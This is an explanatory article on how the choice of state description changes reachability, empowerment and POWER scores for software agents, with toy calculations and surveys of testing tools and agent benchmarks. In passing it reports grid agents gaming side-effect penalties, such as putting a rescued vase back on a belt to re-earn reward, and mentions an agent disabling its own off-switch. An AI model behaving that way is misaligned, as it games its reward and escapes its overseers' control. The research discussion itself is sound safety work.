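# How the choice of state description affects reachability and power scores for software agents

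## What do reachability and power measures count?

Reachability and power measures score an agent by how many different situations it can bring about. They come from information theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from trial and reward. AI safety researchers use them to penalise an agent for closing off options and to estimate how much control an agent has over its surroundings. The measures are appealing mainly because neither use requires a list of the agent's goals.

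All of these formulas work on *states*, where a state is everything a model records about the agent's surroundings at one moment. A *state description* is the rule that determines which situations count as the same state. The rule is almost obvious for a robot on a small grid, where the state is the robot's square plus the positions of whatever it can push. It is less obvious for a software agent, which works through files, accounts, messages and APIs (the interfaces by which one program calls another). Deleting a file could count as one change, as several million changed bytes, or as no change if a backup exists. The choice of rule affects the scores, sometimes enough to change which of two agents ranks higher.

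### States, actions and observations

Most of the measures assume a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts in steps. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as five items, (S, A, r, p, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition rule p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The reward function r assigns a number to each state and action. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal value V*(s) is the largest expected total discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from s. Krakovna and colleagues also assume a "noop", an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for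 one step.

States are "Markov" if the present state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next, regardless of earlier history. If a user can restore a deleted file for thirty days, a state that records only "deleted" fails this condition because it leaves out how many days remain.

An *observation* is what the agent receives, which may differ from the state. In *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents that handle customer requests, the state is the contents of a database, which the agent can read or change only through API calls. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test built around customer-records software, the agent likewise receives the conversation and the results of its tool calls, but never the raw records. Different states can produce the same observation, as when two databases differ only in a row the agent never looked up. One state can also produce many observations.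 *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gives the example of a grid position that one message words as "the agent is at (1,2)" and another as "located at x=1, y=2". A tally of distinct messages would count that position twice.

### Counting what is within reach

Suppose a toy workspace has three files. The agent can permanently delete any of them, send a message once, or do nothing, and every action is deterministic. The model records four binary facts, namely whether each file exists and whether the agent has sent the message, so there are 2⁴ = 16 states. At the start, all three files exist and the message is unsent.

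The simplest score is the size of the *reachable set*:

|Reach(s)| = the number of states that some policy reaches from s with probability above zero

From the start, the agent can reach 16 states, since it can delete any combination of files and send the message or not. After it deletes one file, it can reach 8. A step limit can lower the count. From the start, the agent can reach 5 states within one step (including the starting state, by staying put), 11 within two, 15 within three and all 16 within four. The count doesn't depend on probability, so a state that the agent could reach one time in a million counts as much as any other.

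Krakovna and colleagues build a finer measure from the reachability of one state from another:

R(x; y) = the maximum, over policies, of the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps from x to y

With γ set to 1, this is the probability of ever getting from x to y. A discount below 1 makes distant states count for less. *Relative reachability* then compares the current state with a baseline, usually the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing:

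RR = (1/|S|) × the sum over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Relative reachability is the average, over every state in the model, of how much harder that state has become to reach, counting any that have become easier as zero. When the agent deletes one file, the 8 states that contain the file drop from reachability 1 to 0 and the other 8 stay at 1, so relative reachability is 8/16 = 0.5. The name is slightly misleading, because a high score means a large loss. With a discount of 0.99, the same deletion scores about 0.49.

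Krakovna and colleagues wanted a side-effect penalty that grows with the damage. An earlier kind of penalty depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, so it was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In the toy workspace, deleting one file and deleting all three both score the maximum of 1 under that penalty, while relative reachability gives 0.5 and 0.875. They tested both penalties on a grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent could take a short path that pushed the box permanently into a corner, or a slightly longer one that left it movable. It took the short path under the older penalty with every baseline they tried, and the longer one under relative reachability.

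The toy workspace doesn't show why the choice of baseline matters, because nothing in it changes by itself. In another grid by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. An agent that compared everything with the starting state took the dish off the belt, because the starting state would be unreachable once the diner ate the sushi. In a third grid, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. An agent that had a discounted penalty and compared everything with a world in which it had never acted saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoided both behaviours. Krakovna and colleagues offer these very small worlds as a proof of concept.

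A state within reach can also be worth a great deal or nothing, and a plain average over states cannot register that. *Attainable utility*, how well an agent could do at a given goal from its present state, generalises the idea. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a set of reward functions and measure how far an action changes the agent's ability to score well on each. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation the average change is:

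AU = (1/number of reward functions) × the sum over reward functions r of |V_r(baseline) − V_r(current)|

Here V_r is the optimal value under reward function r. Relative reachability is the special case in which each state has its own reward function, which gives 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent cannot collect the same reward twice. With 16 such functions and no discount, deleting a file scores 0.5, as before. Because the measure takes the absolute value of the difference, it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its own off-switch gains ability, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalise that.

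Surprisingly, as few as five extra reward functions were enough for the agent to avoid side effects in their small grids, even though they drew the functions at random, without any information about what the designers wanted. They take this as evidence that the ability to reach one goal tends to go along with the ability to reach others. Extending the method takes a lot of computation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that it requires the optimal values for every extra reward function, offers no principled way to set the penalty's strength, and guarantees nothing about how often violations occur.

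### Empowerment

*Empowerment* treats the world as a communication line. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, asked what would happen if an agent could choose any sequence of n actions freely: how much information about that choice would turn up in its sensor n steps later? Applied to states, the formula is:

Empowerment(s) = the maximum, over ways of choosing a₁…aₙ, of I(a₁…aₙ ; state after n steps)

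The quantity I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its maximum is called channel capacity. An agent whose actions make no difference has zero bits. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that in a world without chance, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. The toy workspace therefore gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits if n is at least 4, and log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, for one step. Deleting a file lowers the long-run figure to 3 bits.

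When actions have chance outcomes, empowerment no longer depends only on the number of reachable outcomes. Suppose the agent can either do nothing or make a single attempt to send the message, and the attempt fails half the time. Two outcomes are still reachable, but an unsent message no longer reveals whether the agent tried. The capacity is 0.32 bits, reached when the agent tries two times in five, compared with 1 bit if attempts always succeeded. Empowerment therefore increases with how reliably the agent can control the outcome, while the size of the reachable set depends only on which outcomes are possible.

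Klyubin and colleagues measured only what reaches the agent's own sensor, so control it can never perceive does not count. If the toy agent cannot check whether the message went out, it scores 3 bits at the start under their version instead of 4. Song and colleagues define their variant over the underlying states to capture the agent's true influence. *Active Inference* (2026) also distinguishes the control an agent has, which follows from the true transition rule, from the control it believes it has, which follows from its own model of that rule. An agent that had never discovered the send button would believe it had 3 bits of control.

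Empowerment also doesn't measure *which* states the agent can reach. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent swapped the sushi on the belt for a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, even though one set of possibilities had replaced another. Relative reachability would count the lost possibilities.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function that assigns a number to each state, draw such functions at random from some distribution, and average how well an optimal agent would do:

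POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the expected value of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in the starting state s. It is subtracted because the agent did not choose that state. The total of all future rewards grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so multiplying by the fraction in front converts it to something like an average reward per step.

This example gives each of the 16 states in the toy workspace its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With γ near 1, delay barely reduces a reward's value, so the agent goes to the best state it can reach and stays there by doing nothing. Its average reward is then the best of 16 draws. The expected best of n draws is n/(n + 1), so POWER is 16/17, or about 0.94. After one deletion, the agent can reach only 8 states, and POWER falls to 8/9, or about 0.89. With γ near 0, only the next step counts. The agent then chooses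 among 5 states at first and 4 after the deletion, so POWER falls from 5/6 to 4/5.

POWER also depends on the chosen distribution over reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution gave reward only in the state where all the files are gone and the message is sent, then with γ near 1, deleting files would not reduce the agent's POWER.

Turner and colleagues prefer their measure to empowerment partly because empowerment requires a fixed number of steps. In a small world they draw, the score depends on whether that number is odd or even, so it never converges as the number grows. (In the toy workspace the option of doing nothing prevents this, and the score stays at 4 bits from the fourth step on.) They also object that empowerment measures only control over the final state, not over the path to it. Empowerment can meet this objection if it is defined over whole trajectories,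 as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) do in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. In a world without chance, this means counting distinguishable histories. The toy workspace has 209 of them over four steps, because the order and timing of the deletions now count, and the score rises from 4 bits to 7.7.

The table puts the measures side by side, with γ near 1 for POWER and no discount for relative reachability.

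| Workspace | Reachable states | Relative reachability (loss against the untouched workspace) | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 16 | 0 | 4 bits | 0.94 |
| One file deleted | 8 | 0.5 | 3 bits | 0.89 |
| Two files deleted | 4 | 0.75 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| Three files deleted | 2 | 0.875 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| Three files deleted, message sent | 1 | 0.94 | 0 bits | 0.50 |

Every column here is a function of the number of reachable states, so all of them put the rows in the same order, but they weight the steps differently. Relative reachability assigns more than half of its total loss to the first deletion. Empowerment falls by one bit at each step. POWER falls only slightly at first and most at the end, because the best of 8 random rewards is nearly as good as the best of 16, while the best of 1 is much worse than the best of 2. Sending the message changes each score exactly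 as much as deleting a file, regardless of what the message says.

The scores also describe what an agent could do, regardless of what it will do. Turner and colleagues point out a problem with this. One policy open to anyone who buys a lottery ticket is to pick the one that will win, but we wouldn't normally call a ticket buyer powerful for that reason, because nobody knows in advance which ticket it is. They sketch a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows. For language-model agents, Song and colleagues similarly use an "effective" empowerment that counts only the information carried by the actions an agent actually takes.

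### Rating an agent without listing its goals

The usual way to judge an agent is to write a function that specifies what it should achieve and check the agent against it. Klyubin and colleagues were unhappy with having to design a new function for every system. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank and money in a bank account seem unrelated, but that each gives the organism that has it more options. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not, and most people immediately say it is, even when they have no bottle to open.

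Reachability and power measures appeal to safety researchers because nobody can list everything an agent ought to leave alone. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because no designer thought to penalise kicking credit cards. A general measure of lost options might catch this even if nobody foresaw it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also want a measure that can recognise when an AI system is amassing power and track how much power people keep as they hand tasks to such systems. Song and colleagues add that tests built around fixed tasks are laborious to make and can miss an agent pursuing something the tests don't cover.

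Governance proposals also use these measures. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents partly by their causal impact and suggests empowerment, scored from 0 to 1, as one way to measure it. A score of 0.67 or above would mark an agent that can significantly reshape its environment. But Klyubin and colleagues measure empowerment in bits, so converting it to a score between 0 and 1 requires dividing by a maximum. If that maximum is the logarithm of the number of states in the model, the toy agent, with its three files and one message, scores 4/4 = 1, which is in the top band.

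Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove in a formal setting that, because empowerment leaves goals out, an assistant told to maximise a person's empowerment can prefer to give them wide influence over things that serve none of their goals. More basically, all of these formulas take the set of states as an input. Relative reachability averages over the states, empowerment depends on which state the actions produce, and POWER gives each state its own reward. Attainable utility uses reward functions instead of states, but a reward function can only distinguish situations that the model already distinguishes.

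Klyubin and colleagues note early in their paper that whether two actions have different results depends on how one describes the result. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if one considers only which page is open, but different results if one includes the feeling of the hand moving. They count whatever the agent's own sensor distinguishes, which for a software agent depends on how someone built its tools. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists a "resolution convention" among the things one must fix before empowerment has a value. Krakovna and colleagues concede that exact relative reachability is not tractable beyond small grids and suggest averaging over "representative states" instead, which someone must choose. The 16 states of the toy workspace came from a decision to record four yes-or-no facts and to leave out what the files contained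 and who read the message.

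## What counts as a distinct state in software?

A company's software has far more to record than four yes-or-no facts, and a modeller can describe its state in several ways. Suppose an agent changes a customer's phone number in a records system. The modeller could describe the result as bytes on a disk, rows in a database, the reply the API now gives, the page a colleague sees, or the text the agent has built up while working. All five are usable state descriptions, but undoing the edit restores the original state under some of them and not others.

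### One edit at five levels

The bytes on disk are usually the most detailed of the five descriptions. The database writes the new number into a storage block, adds an entry to its log of changes, and may leave the old row in place until a cleanup job removes it. If two identical servers receive the same edit, their disks will probably differ afterward because each server records its own clock times and random identifiers. Even this description leaves out any changes still in memory and any email the edit triggered, which is now on somebody else's machine.

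A description in terms of logical files or database rows ignores where the data is stored, so the order of the rows and the layout of the storage blocks don't count. Editing a number in a record changes one field of one row. But many tables also have a "last modified" column, and many systems add a row to an audit table for every edit. If the description includes these, changing the number and then changing it back produces a new state; otherwise it restores the old one.

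The API's reply covers only the fields that the caller may see, and often only the first part of a long list. A cache can keep returning the old number for some minutes after the row changes. The reply may also contain a random request identifier that is not in any customer row. An exact comparison of replies would then count a new state every time the agent queried the API.

The rendered page adds formatting, adverts and phrases such as "updated just now", and it may hide all but the last four digits of the number.

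One way to describe the state is by the agent's transcript, the record of every message, tool call and result so far. Two agents that make the same edit but word their messages differently are then in different states. Because a transcript only grows, an agent cannot return to an earlier state, even by restoring an old value. If a colleague deleted half the database, the transcript would stay the same until the agent checked.

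The table shows which descriptions register a change in each of six cases. Here, "rows" excludes modification times and audit entries. The reply and the page are the ones for this customer, fetched without a cache and compared without the request identifier.

| Event | Bytes on the database's disk | Rows | API reply | Page | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent changes the number | changed | changed | changed | changed | changed |
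| Agent changes it, then restores it | changed | same | same | same | changed |
| Agent drafts a note and discards it | same | same | same | same | changed |
| Database compacts its files overnight | changed | same | same | same | same |
| Colleague edits a different customer | changed | changed | same | same | same |
| Page shows a new advert | same | same | same | changed | same |

Every pair of columns differs in at least one entry. In this example, the API reply is a coarsening of the database rows, since anything that changes the reply also changes a row. But the page distinguishes states by adverts that aren't stored on the database's disk, and the transcript distinguishes them by drafts the agent never saved. The five levels therefore can't be ranked from fine to coarse, and a modeller can't capture every distinction by choosing the lowest one.

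### What file-system testers leave out

Software testers must choose a state description before they start, because a testing tool that cannot recognise a state it has already visited will keep exploring the same states. *Metis* (Liu, Adkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that recognises visited states when testing file systems, the parts of an operating system that store and name files. The tool performs the same operation on two file systems and compares the results, treating any discrepancy as a possible bug. If the operation has led to a state it has seen before, the tool goes back and tries something else.

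Comparing complete disk images would make nearly every operation lead to a "new" state. Ext4, a widely used Linux file system, for example, updates timestamps in a header block during every modifying operation, even when no user-visible file has changed. Liu and colleagues instead compute an "abstract state" from path names, file contents, the directory structure, and each file's permissions, size, number of links, owner and group. They exclude the time a file was last opened, directory sizes (which different file systems calculate differently) and a short list of special folders that only some file systems create. Their tool sorts directory entries before comparing them, so that order doesn't matter, and then reduces everything to a short fingerprint with a standard hash function.

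Liu and colleagues arrived at this list partly by trial and error. Whenever a discrepancy turned out not to be a bug, they changed the abstraction or the set-up by hand until it went away. Free space affects whether a later write succeeds, and they added dummy files to make it equal across the file systems instead of leaving the difference out of the description, as they did with the rest.

The approach worked well for its purpose. Eighteen copies of the tool ran for a month, performed over three billion operations on Ext4 and a purpose-built reference file system, and found no discrepancy between them. Testing other file systems against the same reference then revealed 12 potential bugs in five of them.

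Liu and colleagues argue that their exclusions cannot make them miss a real bug, because no standard specifies the behaviour they exclude. For instance, a well-written program shouldn't rely on the order in which a file system lists a folder. This argument is sound for testing file systems but applies poorly to software agents, because an agent that opens "the first file in the folder" will do different things in two folders that differ only in listing order.

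### When is a web page a new page?

Web testers use crawlers, programs that explore a site by clicking on whatever they find. After each click, the crawler has to determine whether it has reached a new state. Yandrapally, Stocco and Mesbah (2020), in *Near-Duplicate Detection in Web App Model Inference*, crawled thousands of randomly selected sites and classified 1,000 pairs of pages by hand, each pair from a single site. They could see no difference in 441 pairs, and in 284 the pages differed in function or meaning. The remaining 275 were "near-duplicates", which look different but let the user do the same things. Of these, 219 used the same template filled with different data, 45 differed only in decoration such as adverts, and 11 contained an extra copy of something already on the page.

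The strictest rule treats two pages as the same state only if their underlying markup matches character for character. On nine open-source web apps, this rule produced 1,313 states. Yandrapally and colleagues sorted the same pages by hand according to their purpose and counted 216 functional pages. The gap varied widely between apps, enough to change which one looks bigger. A task-board app had 150 states and 10 functional pages, while a password manager had 99 and 23.

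Looser rules merge two pages when the distance between them is below some threshold. Yandrapally and colleagues tried ten ways of comparing pages, using the markup, the text or a screenshot, and found no threshold that worked across sites. They scored each resulting model with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model includes more of the functional pages and fewer duplicates. A threshold optimised on random websites gave an average F1 of 0.24, and one optimised on the particular app gave 0.42, which is still poor.

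Thresholds have a logical problem too. If A is the same state as B, and B the same as C, then A should be the same as C, but a threshold doesn't guarantee this. A page listing 20 phones may be close enough to one listing 21, which is close enough to one listing 22, and so on up to 200, though the pages with 20 and 200 phones are far apart. Which pages the crawler merges then depends on which ones it saw first.

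The hardest cases were pages where a click adds or deletes something, such as a table row. Each time the crawler returned to such a page, it could add another row and so create a new state, endlessly. As a result, one of the better methods fell from an F1 of 0.95 at the start of a crawl to 0.45 at the end.

*Neural Embeddings for Web Testing* (Kanaththage, Starace and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-set threshold with a learned one, using neural networks trained on pairs of pages that people had labelled as distinct or duplicate. The best version reached an F1 of 96% at spotting near-duplicates and 81% at covering an app's functional pages, and tests generated from its models exercised 12% more code on average than tests from the leading earlier methods. However, the network learns to reproduce human judgements about which differences matter when testing an app's functions. A tester would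 treat an address book with 501 contacts as the same page as one with 500, so a measure of side effects that used the testers' description would miss an agent deleting a contact, even though the deletion matters to the user.

### Web agents that map a site first

Several recent web agents explore a site in advance and store it as a graph, with pages as points and actions as the connections between them. They differ in what counts as one point. *Go-Browse* (2025), a method for collecting training data, uses one point per web address. *SynWeaver* (2026) also reduces addresses to templates, which could treat two different customers' pages as one point, and it stops exploring buttons and links that duplicate ones it already knows. *WebChallenger* (2026) records every element it has seen anywhere on the site and skips those it meets again.

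*WebNavigator* (2026) gives the most exact definition of a state. It makes a fingerprint of each element's position in the page's structure and combines the set of fingerprints with the web address. Adding, removing or moving any element creates a new state, but changing the text inside an element does not. For example, an agent that opens a customer's page, replaces the phone number and returns to the same address and layout is in the same state as before, but adding a second phone number on a new line would put it in a new state.

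The resulting graphs are small. On the five sites of WebArena, a standard test for web agents, they range from 16 points for a map service to 838 for GitLab, a site for collaborative programming. The explorer searched only one to three steps from the home page, depending on the site, and the developers set that depth by hand. A block list also keeps it away from dangerous operations such as deleting an account. The figure of 838 therefore counts the places the explorer found within two steps of GitLab's home page, and is a poor measure of how many different conditions an agent could leave GitLab in.

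Going back to a state also means different things for web agents and file-system testers. WebChallenger reloads the address it was at before the click, which restores the view but not any record the click deleted. Metis saves and restores the whole file system, and uses the short fingerprint only to recognise states it has already visited. Reloading is usually good enough for navigation. But a measure such as relative reachability depends on whether the agent can actually return to the earlier state, so treating a reload as a return would count a deleted record as recovered.

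### How benchmarks compare end states

A benchmark has to test whether the agent left the software in the correct state at the end of each task. One option is to check whether the agent made the expected tool calls, but Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that matching a reference call does not show that the agent reached the desired final state. Two agents can also make different calls in a different order and leave identical records. Many benchmarks therefore check the end state instead.

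τ-bench compares the database at the end of the conversation with the database that the task's annotated solution would produce. It also checks that the agent's replies include any information the customer needed. The comparison merges everything that leaves no mark in the database. A polite agent and a rude one get the same result, and so does an agent that looked through other customers' orders on the way. In the other direction, the comparison splits on any stored field, whether the difference is a refund to the wrong card or something trivial. A successor from 2025, τ²-bench, lets the simulated customer act on the environment too, for instance by changing settings on a phone, and so the state has to include the phone.

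AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps such as email and payments, allows for more than one correct result. Its tests check that the final database contains the changes a task requires and that the agent made no changes beyond those the task allows. An agent that returns the right order but also cancels another one fails. This approach resembles the side-effect penalties described earlier, except that somebody has to list the acceptable changes for every task. The general measures were meant to avoid that kind of list.

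Badmus and Pandey (2026), in *PowerDAG*, apply the same kind of comparison to a single tool call. Their system lets a language model run engineering studies of local electricity grids, and it needs to know which tools alter something that later tools depend on. If s is the state before a call and s′ the state after it, they define:

Read tool: s′ = s. Write tool: s′ ≠ s.

Each label is checked by comparing the environment before and after the call. This exposes hidden side effects that occur during the call. A tool that queues an email for later delivery would still pass as Read unless the comparison included the queue. One comparison also isn't enough to show that a tool only reads, because an update tool can leave the state unchanged, for instance when the new phone number is the same as the old one.

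Whether an action counts as a Read or a Write also depends on the level of description. Fetching a customer's record is a Read at the level of the customer's row. It becomes a Write if the system keeps a "last viewed" field and the description includes it. At the level of bytes, it is very often a Write because servers log requests. Badmus and Pandey compare "persistent objects" in the simulator and its registry, which suits their purpose.

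They also show why the tool's own reply is a bad substitute for this comparison. If the agent runs the power-flow solver without first updating the grid model, the solver still returns a success message, even though it has solved the wrong grid. A description built from return messages would put the correct run and the wrong one in the same state.

### Which merges are safe?

All of these descriptions throw something away, and what they throw away sometimes comes back to matter. The formulas for reachability and power need states that are Markov, and merged states have to meet that condition too. Let φ(x) be the merged state that contains the detailed situation x. Then whenever φ(x) = φ(y), the following must hold for every action a and every merged state m:

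P(next merged state is m | x, a) = P(next merged state is m | y, a)

In words, the next merged state may depend only on the present merged state and the action, and any detail hidden inside the merged state must make no further difference. (Bisimulation, a stricter relation that a later section covers, builds on this idea.)

A sensible state description can easily fail when a service has a rate limit. Suppose a service accepts 100 calls an hour and then refuses any more until the hour is over. A modeller records only whether the customer's number is the old one or the new one and whether the service is accepting calls. This merges "no calls used" with "99 calls used", since the service is accepting calls in both. If the agent then makes one call, the service goes on accepting calls in the first situation but stops in the second. The same action in the same merged state can therefore lead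 to different merged states, depending on a call count that the description leaves out.

A modeller can still estimate the probabilities from logs, which makes the mistake hard to notice. If the logged calls were spread evenly over the allowance, one in every 100 of them used it up. The model then gives every call a 1% chance of triggering a refusal, and the agent a 0.99⁵⁰, or roughly 61%, chance of making 50 calls without triggering one. The true figure is 100% for an agent that has used none of its allowance and zero for one that has used 99 calls. The estimate also depends on the habits of whoever made the logged calls, when it should depend only on the service. If the logs came from an agent that never makes more than ten calls an hour, they would contain no refusals, and the estimated chance of refusal would be zero, as if the service had no limit.

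The repair is to record the number of calls used, from 0 to 100, and the time until the allowance resets. In whole minutes, that turns 4 states into 2 × 101 × 60 = 12,120, and all but a handful of the distinctions concern something nobody cares about for its own sake. (The next section works out what such a change does to the scores.)

The condition also shows that no list of "noise" is safe everywhere. Dropping the time a file was last opened is harmless in Liu and colleagues' tests, but on a computer that automatically deletes temporary files nobody has opened for ten days, that time determines which files will exist tomorrow. Hidden detail mattered in practice in one of the bugs they found. In the JFFS2 file system, shortening a file and then writing beyond its new end could make the copy in memory differ from the copy on disk. The error appeared when the tool disconnected the file system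 and reconnected it, which cleared the memory. The bug had been in Linux for 16 years, and Liu and colleagues found it only because they had found no better way to save and restore states than disconnecting after every operation.

Some tools detect failures of this kind and repair the description as they run. *Practical GUI Testing of Android Applications via Model Abstraction and Refinement* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presents one called APE, which tests phone apps by tapping through their screens. The paper gives the example of a list of three files in Google Drive whose order can change. An earlier tool treated all entries in a list as alike, so its model had a single action, "tap an entry", which could open any of the three files. Another tool's most detailed setting recorded both the text and the position of each entry, so each new order counted as a new screen. Three files can appear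 in 6 orders, and ten files in more than 3.6 million. Recording only the text gives one screen with three actions, each of which always opens its own file.

APE can find this middle description by itself. It starts with a coarse description, and when the same action in the same state has led to two different next states, it tries to add a detail that separates the two cases. If a refinement splits one old state into more than eight new ones (the default limit), APE undoes it and tries something else. Where the two rules conflict, Gu and colleagues prioritize a small model, so APE leaves some failures of the condition unresolved. In tests on 15 widely used apps, it found 62 distinct crashes, compared with 44, 40 and 31 for three earlier tools. This is good evidence that adapting the description helps to find bugs, though a model can be good for finding bugs and still get many transitions wrong.

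APE's rule is also stricter than the condition. If sending a message fails half the time and no record could help predict which attempts fail, the condition is satisfied because the probability of failure is one half whatever the history. But APE would detect two outcomes from one state and search for a missing detail.

A description can satisfy the condition and still be useless. Gu and colleagues note that if every screen counts as the same state, no action leads to two different states, so the model is consistent but worthless. At the other extreme, the full transcript gives endlessly many states and always satisfies the condition, because it contains all the history that could have made a difference. Many descriptions between these extremes usually satisfy it too, so the condition alone isn't enough to choose one.

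*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) shows how to reduce a language-model agent's transcripts to a small set of states and how to test the result. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts that can be read from any transcript. The paper's file-system sandbox uses four: whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has received confirmation, and whether it has already issued a destructive call. Every transcript, however long, then falls into one of 16 combinations. The paper also reduces tool calls to a short list of action types. If an argument matters, such as whether a deletion is inside the protected directory, either the action type or the state must include it.

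The test for this condition checks, for each combination of state and action with enough data, whether the next state depends on the state *before* the present one. When the description included all four facts, the test found no such dependence in any of the 15 combinations it could examine. When the fact about confirmation was removed, it found dependence in 4 of 7. The description no longer recorded whether the agent had been given confirmation, but the agent's earlier steps carried information about it.

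Looking further back requires more data. When Baheri and Wei took the previous action into account as well as the previous state, the largest difference they measured in the damaged description rose from 0.18 to 0.63, out of a maximum of 2. But the test now flagged only 2 of the 7 combinations, because each comparison used fewer examples. They conclude that the test can show that a set of facts is inadequate but never that it is adequate. The test would probably miss the rate limit, because the previous merged state is "accepting calls" both after two calls and after 99, and a test that looks one step back can't tell them apart.

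## How do scores change with a finer or coarser description?

The toy workspace, with its three files and one message, scored 4 bits of empowerment because its model recorded four yes-or-no facts. Suppose the files and the agent's abilities stay exactly as they were and only the record changes. An analyst who wants to know only whether the folder is empty has 2 states. Recording which files exist gives 8 states, and adding the message gives 16. Another analyst also records the order in which the agent did things, as an audit log would. The agent can do four things, each of them once, so the number of possible logs is:

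1 + 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 65

The terms count the logs with no entries, one entry, two, three and four. For instance, there are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to do two of the four things in order. (The 209 histories counted earlier also record the step at which each action happened.)

The table gives the scores when the agent has at least four steps. The last column is the undiscounted relative reachability score for deleting one file.

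| What the model records | States | Empowerment at the start | Empowerment after one deletion | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the folder is empty | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Which files exist | 8 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 0.5 |
| Files and message | 16 | 4 bits | 3 bits | 0.5 |
| Files, message and order of actions | 65 | 6.02 bits | 4 bits | 0.75 |

Under the first description, deleting a file lowers neither score, because the agent can still leave the folder either empty or not. Under the last description, deleting it lowers the power score by two bits and puts three quarters of the states out of reach. This loss has little to do with the file. Sending the message first would lower both scores by the same amount, because either action rules out every log that begins with a different action.

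### Why merging outcomes never adds bits

Each description in the table is a coarsening of the one below it, and empowerment rises from row to row. This holds in general. Let A be the agent's actions, S the detailed state they lead to, and φ(S) the merged state that contains S. For any way of choosing the actions:

I(A; S) = I(A; φ(S)) + I(A; S | φ(S))

The last term is the information about the actions that the exact state still provides once the merged state is known. It can't be negative, so I(A; φ(S)) can't exceed I(A; S). Xie proves this in *Lecture 4* of an information theory course as a case of the data-processing inequality, the result that processing data never adds information about its source.

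Empowerment is the maximum of this information over all ways of choosing actions. Merging outcomes never raises empowerment, because the way of choosing actions that is best under the merged description carries at least as many bits under the detailed one, where another way may carry more. Merging also never raises the number of reachable states, because every reachable merged state contains at least one reachable detailed state, and no detailed state belongs to two merged ones.

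Merging states leaves the reachable count unchanged only if it never joins two states that the agent can reach. In a world without chance, the same condition applies to empowerment. In a world with chance, empowerment can stay the same even when some reachable states are merged. It does so if, for at least one optimal way of choosing actions, the discarded detail gives no further information about what the agent did. Statisticians call such a merged description "sufficient".

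A finer description can raise scores or leave them unchanged. Salge and colleagues describe a grid experiment with both results, in which an agent moves around a room with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box, including the box's position in the description raises the scores near the box, because two routes to the same square can leave it in different places. If the box is immovable, including its position changes no scores. Salge and colleagues point out that sensing the pushable box lets the agent tell more situations apart but doesn't let it bring about any more of them.

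Researchers sometimes choose the description deliberately. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that if only the agent's location counts, a high score means influence over where the agent will be. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes the choice in the formula as a matrix that selects the parts of the state an agent seeks to control. Both papers let the designer choose the description, which is reasonable when the aim is to produce a certain behaviour, but less so when the aim is to measure how powerful somebody else's agent is.

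### Merging the model as well as the outcome

The proof uses the detailed model to work out what happens and merges states only at the end. Building the whole model from merged states can give a higher score than the detailed model does.

Suppose the description records only whether the folder is empty, and the agent has one step. With three files present, it cannot empty the folder, so its true score is 0 bits. Suppose the analyst then estimates a two-state model from the logs of an agent that always clears the whole folder. In those logs, one deletion in three empties the folder, so the model gives every deletion a one-in-three chance of doing so. The score for "not empty" is then 0.20 bits, and the analyst would wrongly report that the agent has some control when three files are present.

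On average, the error goes the other way. With three, two and one files left, the true one-step scores are 0, 0 and 1 bit, which average 0.33 bits. Salge and colleagues report more generally that knowing less about the starting situation never raises average empowerment. But this doesn't help an analyst who reports the score of one particular situation.

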